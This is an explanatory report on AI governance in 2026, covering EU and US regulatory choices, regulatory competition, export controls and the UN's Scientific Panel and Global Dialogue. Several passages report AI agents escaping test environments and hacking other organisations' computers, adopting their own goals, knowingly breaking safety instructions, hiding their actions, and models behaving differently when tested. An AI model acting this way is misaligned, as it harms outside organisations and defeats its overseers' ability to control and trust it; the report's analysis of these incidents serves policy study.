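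A week after the member governments approved the delay, a senior Commission official told the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva that the world should avoid a race to the bottom. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, reports the remark.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

The US government openly cites competition as its reason for limiting AI regulation. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, Trump said the country leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists continued global leadership among the order's aims.

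Under the order, security agencies design classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and one clause rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence. The order sets no consequence for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Tanner and colleagues add that it states no purpose for the 30 days beyond determining whether the model is covered, and gives the government's main standards agency only a consultative role.

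The 2026 order is weaker than President Biden's order of October 2023 but adds something to what was in place just before it. Biden's order required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

It is harder to show that foreign competition caused the change. Trump's party generally dislikes regulation and the industry had lobbied for light rules, so his administration might well have issued the same order even if China had no AI companies. The order also only asserts that light rules produced America's lead. The United States already had more capital, chips and researchers than its rivals before either president wrote a rule about frontier AI.

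The administration has gone further with its own suppliers, ordering agencies in a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. This puts commercial pressure on companies to loosen their own safety rules.

### Britain's changing reasons

Britain had no general AI law to weaken. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. In government, the party has given several explanations for not introducing a bill.

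In November 2025, a minister told the House of Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of any AI bill, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records. In July 2026, another minister, when asked about AI legislation, pointed to a bill on "regulation for growth", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a letter to a parliamentary committee that September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

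Kanishka Narayan then told his party's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that the country lacked the data centres and energy to build superintelligence. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from being banned from developing a model.

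On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes to agree on the principles through the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for a bill.

The reasons changed while the decision stayed the same, so the newest reason is probably not the full explanation. It is still reasonable, because if governments hold back only when they trust others to do the same, as in one version of the two-state game, building that trust first makes sense. Britain's record of seeking that trust is mixed, however. As of September, it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). Two months later,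 Burnham made the same principle his central demand.

Waiting for other countries also makes more sense for some harms than for others. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI law and a single regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline without good cause, and face recognition in public places. British prisons and employers cannot move abroad, so Britain could regulate their use of AI without waiting. The government's reply in November stressed the role of existing regulators.

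Britain is acting on cybersecurity without waiting for other countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promises a law that would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would introduce tougher fines.

### What happened in older fields

AI laws are too new to test statistically for a race to the bottom, but economists and political scientists have looked for one in other areas of regulation for decades. They distinguish between companies moving away from strict rules and governments loosening rules to stop companies from leaving, since either can happen without the other.

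Pollution is the classic case. The US Clean Air Act put stricter controls on counties with dirty air. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone (2002) used 1.75 million observations of individual factories to compare polluting plants in those counties with similar plants elsewhere. Between 1972 and 1987, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs moved to other American counties, so the national loss was smaller.

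*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) found a similar effect across borders. Across 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986, American net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. Strict rules did push some production abroad, but Congress still tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

Governments have competed much more clearly over corporate tax. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano examined 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. When other countries cut their headline rates by an average of one percentage point, a typical country cut its own by roughly 0.7 points. This happened only among countries that let capital move freely, which is good evidence that the cuts were caused by competition rather than a shared change in economic thinking.

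Labour standards moved in both directions. *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) followed 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong legal protection for workers tended to have stronger labour laws themselves, though the link with workplace practices was weaker. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), which used data on 135 countries from 1985 to 2002, found that countries lowered their standards when competitors did, more so in enforcement than in the text of the law.

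AI resembles each of these cases in part. A company can move a training run more easily than a steel mill, though it still needs chips, power and permission to build. The most useful warning, from the labour studies, is that a government can keep an impressive AI law but let it weaken by understaffing the regulator. Counting laws would not reveal this. EU legislators seem to have seen the risk, because they wrote into the Omnibus that the Commission should give the AI Office enough money and experts.

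### How EU rules reach other countries

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. She argued that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world if it has a large market, capable regulators and strict standards. The rules must also cover something that cannot easily move elsewhere, usually consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make separate versions for separate markets. Scholars call it a de facto effect when companies change their products worldwide, and a de jure effect when foreign legislatures copy the law.

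Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written before the AI Act was final. They compare the cost of following EU rules everywhere with the cost of maintaining two versions of a product, which depends largely on how early in development the versions must diverge. If a European rule concerns training data, a separate version means training a second model, so the company may prefer to use a single compliant model everywhere. If the rule only requires an on-screen notice, the company can easily show it only to Europeans. They expected both kinds of effect for parts of the Act, and thought the de facto kind especially likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

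Nobody can test that last prediction until the high-risk duties apply, but there is some evidence from general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, and they probably wouldn't assess the same model's dangers less carefully for other markets. But these companies had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, so the EU may have strengthened an existing practice rather than started a new one.

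Meta refused to sign. It had also barred companies based in the EU, through the licences of some models in its open-weight Llama series, from using the versions that handle images. Meta needed only a few lines in a licence to separate the European market from the rest, and Bradford's theory predicts no effect when a company can separate markets in this way.

Legislatures elsewhere have borrowed selectively from the EU's AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a category of "high-impact" AI that resembles the EU's high-risk list, and it requires large foreign providers to name a local representative. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, around 20,000 dollars. Korea's duties took effect almost two years before the new start date for the European ones. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with risk categories in December 2024. In the United States, Colorado came closest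 to the European model with a 2024 law on AI used in hiring, lending and similar decisions, but postponed it before it took effect. Japan's 2025 AI law, by contrast, promotes research and use and contains no fines.

So the structure of the EU law has spread further than its penalties. It is also hard to know how much of the resemblance comes from copying, because sorting AI by risk is a fairly obvious idea and the OECD and others had promoted similar principles before the Act.

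### Fines in Brussels, disclosure in Sacramento

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the Omnibus, the AI Office now also supervises products built on general-purpose models when the same company or group makes both, with some exceptions. It can demand information, inspect premises and make a company's promises binding.

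The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' computers.

California, where many frontier AI developers are based, regulates them under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The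 law also protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer above the $500 million threshold.

California's SB 53 is evidence against a simple race to the bottom, because the state passed it despite having more frontier AI business to lose than anywhere else. But a year earlier Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, after OpenAI and others warned that it would drive engineers and companies out of the state. SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose what they do. It resembles the safety part of the EU's code of practice, but both grew out of frameworks that the companies were already writing, so the resemblance is weak evidence that California followed the EU.

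### Where territorial law runs out

Legislators can regulate what companies sell in their territory much more easily than what the companies did before the sale. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London for copying its pictures to train an image generator. Breese reports that by the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom, and it dropped that claim. A developer can avoid British copyright law on training, however strict it may be, by training somewhere else.

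A second gap concerns models that a company keeps for itself. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those placed on the EU market. Its recitals exclude a model used for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product for others and people's rights are not affected. This gap matters more now that companies use AI in their own laboratories to build their next models, often before any customer has seen the model they are using. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". SB 53 addresses internal use better because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks it poses.

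The agent incidents of 2026 have opened a related dispute over what the AI Act covers. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a system or model before it reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), that some lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. But the same paragraph of the Act says the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks an outside server is certainly operating in those conditions. The companies could reply that they never meant to test it there. It would also matter whether the model was already on sale in Europe.

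If the lawyers are right, the EU could fine a company for poor paperwork about a finished model but not for a dangerous experiment with an unfinished one. The harm from such experiments can cross borders. Breese mentions reports that agents from American laboratories attacked government bodies in Australia and Canada as well as the United States.

Once an open-weight model is published, the law has little control over how it is used. The new EU ban on sexual deepfake generators is one attempt to deal with this. A provider that runs its system through a website can monitor and block misuse, and the ban's recitals suggest that it should. The recitals ask other providers only for corrections that are reasonable given how they released the system, citing open-source releases as an example. The ban therefore also applies to anyone who uses a system to make such images. Police can enforce that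 against a person in Lyon, but hardly against someone on another continent who downloaded the same model.

### What a host state can do to everyone else

The home governments of frontier companies can stop a model before it leaves the country, which importing countries cannot do.

By the start of July 2026 the US government had put a hold on Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models. Cameron Kerry of Brookings called the hold an embargo and argued that it damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Executive Order 14409, then only a month old, had ruled out a licensing system, but a government can evidently keep a model from its users without one. Foreign governments and customers who had planned to use Fable 5 had no vote in the decision. Such a hold could protect them from a dangerous model, but it could also serve as a bargaining tool in a dispute unrelated to safety.

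On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

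Even a simplified licence for open-source exports would let Beijing stop an open-weight model before it is published. After that, no one can stop it, so a European ban comes too late. Beijing might use this power to keep dangerous abilities from criminals or valuable ones from competitors, and foreigners would struggle to tell which.

### Which route has the evidence behind it?

Governments' fear of falling behind is the best supported of the four ways in which looser rules abroad could undercut rules at home. European and American officials have cited competitiveness as a reason for lighter or later rules, and the EU postponed duties that the Commission had refused to pause a year earlier. But the EU's changes were limited to a delay and some exemptions, and the duties on the most powerful models remain in place.

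Harm from abroad is also well documented since the agent incidents, and national law protects least against it. Products made under looser rules are a large problem when anyone can download them, but a smaller one when a company sells them, because the EU can fine the company or shut it out. There is least evidence that developers leave. The polluting factories show that companies can move, but for frontier AI the evidence is still mostly warnings from companies and surveys of founders' intentions. A legislature considering an AI law should give threats to leave less weight than they usually receive, at least when the law covers products sold in its own market.

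## What has the UN's scientific panel on AI done, and how independent is it?

Few governments can check what AI companies tell them about their own models. The Scientific Panel is meant to help by giving every country the same assessment of the evidence. Governments have good reason to rely on that assessment only if the panel's members are free of pressure from companies, powerful states and the UN itself.

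### Two new bodies out of seven proposals

Guterres launched a High-level Advisory Body in 2023 to recommend how to govern AI, and its experts proposed a scientific panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel was one of seven proposals in their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). They considered a world AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend one at that stage.

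Days later, in September 2024, the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, and committed to setting up a panel and a dialogue on AI. Negotiating the details in New York took several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly adopted them in August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

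| What the Advisory Body proposed | What states did |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel with yearly reports and quarterly digests | Created it, with one report a year and briefs when the members see a need |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | Created it, but once a year for up to two days |
| An exchange for AI standards | Called on standards bodies to work together |
| A network for capacity-building (help with skills, data, computing power and institutions) | Encouraged UN bodies to help within their existing budgets |
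| A global fund for AI | Asked the Secretary-General for financing options; the fund was still a proposal in July 2026 |
| A global framework for AI data | Sent data governance in general to a working group |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Left AI to an office that covers all digital technology |

States created the Panel and the Dialogue, whose main work is writing and discussion, and postponed most of the measures that would have cost significant money. The final resolution also limits both bodies to non-military matters, so the Panel has no mandate to assess autonomous weapons. An early United Nations draft from June 2025 had mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the Compact.

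### Forty members and two votes against

The resolution required Guterres to hold an open call and propose 40 experts, balanced by region and gender. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed about 2,600 candidates, according to an Associated Press story in the Inquirer.

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and eight members are from Africa. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. All members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

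Nobody asked for a vote on the resolution in August 2025, but the United States demanded one when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

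The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" advanced technology. The US government also refused to "cede authority over AI" and complained that the selection of Panel members lacked transparency. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom the Ukrainian delegate linked to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

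The Panel has no power to regulate, so the American objection is hard to apply to it today. The objection makes more sense as a worry about the future, because if most governments come to accept a single account of what AI can do, advocates of international rules will find it easier to argue for them.

### Who pays, and who does the paperwork

Like the Global Dialogue, the Panel relies only on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, which must be public. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) named four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector.

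UN staff do much of the supporting work. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters.

Governments had wanted a somewhat different arrangement, Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He says states wanted UN agencies to provide only administrative help, because the agencies compete for donations and for control of AI work. States were also unwilling to leave the secretariat to the digital office and wanted to draw on a wider group of agencies.

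The Assembly also kept influence over the Panel because it may reconsider the Panel's mandate at a review of the Compact in September 2027. Members serve until February 2029, so if they annoy enough governments, the Assembly could change the mandate halfway through their terms.

### Governments do not approve the text

People often compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments have received joint assessments of climate science since 1990. The main difference is that governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while Resolution 79/325 does not provide for such approval of the Panel's work. The Panel stated in September 2026 that its findings need no UN review or approval.

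The International AI Safety Report more closely resembles the UN panel. It grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023. About 100 experts, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, wrote the 2025 edition, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The chair is ultimately responsible for the text, according to the interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024).

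| | Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Benefits, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI |
| Role of governments in choosing experts | The General Assembly appoints all 40 | Governments nominate most candidates | Governments nominate some |
| Last word on the text | The members, by broad consensus | Governments, for the summary | The chair |
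| Timing | Yearly, plus briefs | Every six to seven years | Yearly since 2025, after an interim edition in 2024 |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, which takes time and lets each of them soften sentences it dislikes. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda. The Panel is faster and freer than the IPCC, but no government has to endorse its findings.

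Before the final negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes but not rewrite it. States did not adopt this compromise.

The Safety Report does part of the Panel's job in more depth. Its 2026 edition runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and covers risks from deepfakes to biological weapons. The Panel also covers benefits, languages and development, and its members were backed by a UN vote. But Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so governments should not count agreement between the two about the dangers of advanced AI as two separate opinions.

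### Science without recommendations

The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula the IPCC also uses. Panel members may describe the likely effects of different policies but may not tell governments which to choose. The United Nations University (2025) recommends the same restraint for scientific bodies of this kind, as long as decision-makers can apply the results directly. The rule also made the Panel easier for states to accept, since they disagree about what AI policy should achieve.

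The Panel has not always kept to the rule. In July, it wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems. It called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and suggested that the Secretary-General's proposed fund might help poorer countries. It also assumed that the UN is the foremost forum for cross-border risks of this scale.

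A scientist may sincerely believe that last point, but the United States had disputed it during the vote on the Panel's members. A panel that the UN created and helps to staff should have argued for it with particular care. Guterres went further at the launch, where his message to governments was "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The Panel did not write this, but a sceptical government could easily confuse the UN chief's policy with the scientists' findings.

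### What the Panel found in July

The members first met in March 2026 and published the preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Their central finding was that AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it.

They gave several reasons why measurement falls behind. AI companies design many of the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the results that government experts see. A model may have memorised a test's answers during training. Tests also become too easy. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. Some models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a good result harder to trust.

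The Panel calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act now must rely on thin evidence, but if they wait for more, they may act too late. Existing policies offer limited guidance. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from codes of ethics to binding laws, and found that their real-world effectiveness is rarely measured.

The members stressed that the benefits of AI depend on local conditions. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved thousands from blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. But in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

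Evidence on jobs also differs between countries. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by roughly 15 percent relative to others, but Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel drew no general conclusion from this, and it also declined to say whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies or how far it has increased the danger of biological attacks. This caution makes its firmer findings more believable.

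### The September brief on AI agents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into parts of the computer systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about this incident on 21 September. The brief relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the non-profit evaluator METR and earlier research.

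The members use "loss of control" to mean that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it.

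The Panel concluded that basic cybersecurity had been neglected, but it considered it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Stopping the agents this time therefore does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

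They also argued that such failures can spread across borders and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This is a good argument for sharing incident reports internationally, but it doesn't show that countries also need a common licence or a world regulator, and the Panel proposed neither. It described methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments.

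The IPCC could not have produced a brief like this within months of an event. But Oweke warns that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" in time for the General Assembly's most important week.

### How independent are the members?

A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not shown its independence from industry or states. The July report names donors but not how much they gave or on what conditions. It contains no declarations of members' interests and does not explain how they settle disagreements. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

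Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest at nomination, and members must keep doing so, although the resolution does not require the disclosures to be published. The critics were also unsure whether states could filter the Panel's findings, but its September statement rules out review by the UN. Governments cannot edit the Panel's text, though they can still influence the Panel through money, appointments and the 2027 review.

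The complaint about disclosure is stronger. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Excluding them would deprive the Panel of useful knowledge, because companies keep much about frontier AI secret. Publishing every member's interests would have little downside, and members could then stay out of decisions that affect their employers.

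The European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish its declarations and set up a committee. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no country's money is tied to a particular report. On the day of the vote, Britain's delegate had made a related request, urging the panel's members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreements, and to publish them.

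The critics also make two complaints about the report's contents. The first is that it relies on figures from AI developers and people close to them, although the Panel itself warns that developers test their own products. There is often no better evidence because developers do this testing themselves, but the Panel's members could mark which figures come from companies. The second complaint is that the Panel pays too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophe. This is hard to reconcile with the July report as a whole, because two of its eight main findings deal mostly with capabilities growing faster than the ability to control them, while the others cover subjects such as unequal access, disinformation and children's rights. The complaint applies more to the choice of subject for the first brief.

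The critics also fear that calling existing laws inadequate will encourage governments to improvise, and cite the 18-day American hold on Fable 5 as an example. But the hold began in June 2026, before the report came out, so it is weak evidence of the report's effect.

### Where are the people who build AI?

The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems. He notes that the OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but that the OECD dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate", and the Panel left it out. Salvaggio fears that laws based on such wording will make it harder to hold companies responsible.

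The definition's wording is odd for a panel that elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges, but its practical effect is probably small. A law can define an AI system without mentioning developers and still give them duties in another article, as the EU's AI Act does by regulating "providers". The definition would matter more if governments copied it into a treaty that gave developers no duties.

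Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) raised the same worry in October in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, which criticised the Panel's brief on agents. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the company failed to contain them. In their view, the Panel made corporate misconduct look like a technical problem by presenting the incident mainly as misalignment. They would rather make companies liable for the damage their systems cause. They also object to reading human motives into the text that agents write while working.

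The Panel had anticipated part of this, noting in the brief that words such as "cheat" do not imply a humanlike mind and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". It also discusses liability, but points out that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care with advanced AI. Some losses may be too large for a single company to cover.

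Both sides could be right about this incident. A company can be negligent in giving an agent too much access, and the agent can also behave in ways that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, and technical research might show them how. The two sides differ more about future systems. Making companies pay for failures may be enough if ordinary security measures will always contain AI agents. But the Panel fears that more capable agents could get around those measures, in which case fines and damages will come after the harm.

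### Will governments listen to a panel they do not control?

Oweke sees a dilemma that more disclosure would not solve. Too much government involvement makes science less credible, but scientists with no connection to governments may produce findings that nobody uses. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The states could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that didn't set out how the Panel would make its own rules. At the IPCC, by contrast, an assembly of all member states decides such matters.

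Richer countries prevailed on the Panel's independence, but developing countries have the most to gain from a panel that answers their questions, because few have their own experts who can assess frontier models. On the day of the vote, China urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue", and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries. The Panel's first brief, about an American laboratory's agents, did little to advance these aims. Governments could suggest topics without influencing the conclusions, much as they help define the IPCC's questions. This would address part of Oweke's concern with little risk to the science.

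Critics also want opposite things from the Panel. Tech Policy Press's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration* faults it for describing the power of a few companies without recommending reforms to redistribute that power. Resolution 79/325 does not allow the Panel to make such recommendations, and making them would confirm American fears of overreach.

### Has any government acted on its work?

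The clearest uses of the Panel's work so far have been within the UN. Its July report informed the first Global Dialogue, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security two days after the September brief came out. Reports and meetings are outputs, though, rather than outcomes such as a law, budget or regulator's decision that officials changed because of the Panel's findings.

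Such a link will be hard to establish even if it exists. The EU's reported plan to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic concerns the kind of behaviour that the Panel analysed, but the companies had disclosed incidents themselves, so the EU could have learned of them without the Panel. The Panel is more likely to make a visible difference in countries without their own AI safety institutes, because officials there have fewer other sources of advice.

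The Panel's first real opportunity to influence governments comes in 2027. Its next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue in May, whose co-chairs must seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), De Mooij urges the co-chairs to use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass". If governments adopt a priority they had resisted and cite the Panel's evidence for it, that would be a first sign of influence.

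## What have governments agreed about AI at the UN?

Governments have agreed at the UN that AI should be safe, respect human rights and help poorer countries develop. They have also agreed to keep discussing it, but they have not accepted any binding rules on AI there. Their votes on AI have become more divided since 2024, when the General Assembly adopted its first two AI resolutions without opposition.

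### Two resolutions that nobody opposed

The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. More than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the Morning Star reported that China was among them. The resolution asked states to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that also serves sustainable development, and to protect human rights whenever people design, develop, deploy or use it. It encouraged governments to develop rules for AI and, in its strongest clause, called on them to stop using any AI system that cannot comply with international human rights law.

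China drafted the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with American support. In it, the Assembly asked richer countries to help poorer ones catch up by sharing knowledge, training people and transferring technology on agreed terms. The Assembly also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase probably aimed at American limits on exports of advanced chips. Both resolutions left out military AI.

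The United States and China could support each other's resolutions because neither required much of them. The texts set no deadlines or funding amounts, and they gave nobody the job of checking what states did. A government that disliked a clause could vote for the resolution and ignore that clause. The US resolution did little to constrain even the United States, which revoked President Biden's order on frontier AI in January 2025, ten months after persuading the Assembly to encourage AI rules.

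### How the first Global Dialogue worked

In 2025 the Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which gives all states a place to discuss AI regularly. The two 2024 resolutions had not created one. The Dialogue's official page, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes it as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing good practices and lessons, and does not include making rules in that description.

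Six months of consultations before the first session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity-building first. Most of the others, who included companies, researchers and campaign groups, put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

Governments' ranking makes sense in an organisation where most members are developing countries without frontier AI companies. A ministry short of computing power or trained staff will worry about that before it worries about a foreign laboratory losing control of a model. The other groups' rankings are harder to interpret because people who write to a UN consultation are not a representative sample of any population. Their responses are not evidence that citizens want safety while only their governments want computing power.

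The session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as co-chairs. Delegates held a plenary meeting on each of four themes:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not
- safe and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

In his opening speech, Secretary-General Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. The Dialogue had no procedure for adopting these proposals.

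The United States took part at a modest level, sending an adviser from the White House science office who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The EU asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline, which is roughly what the Scientific Panel is supposed to provide.

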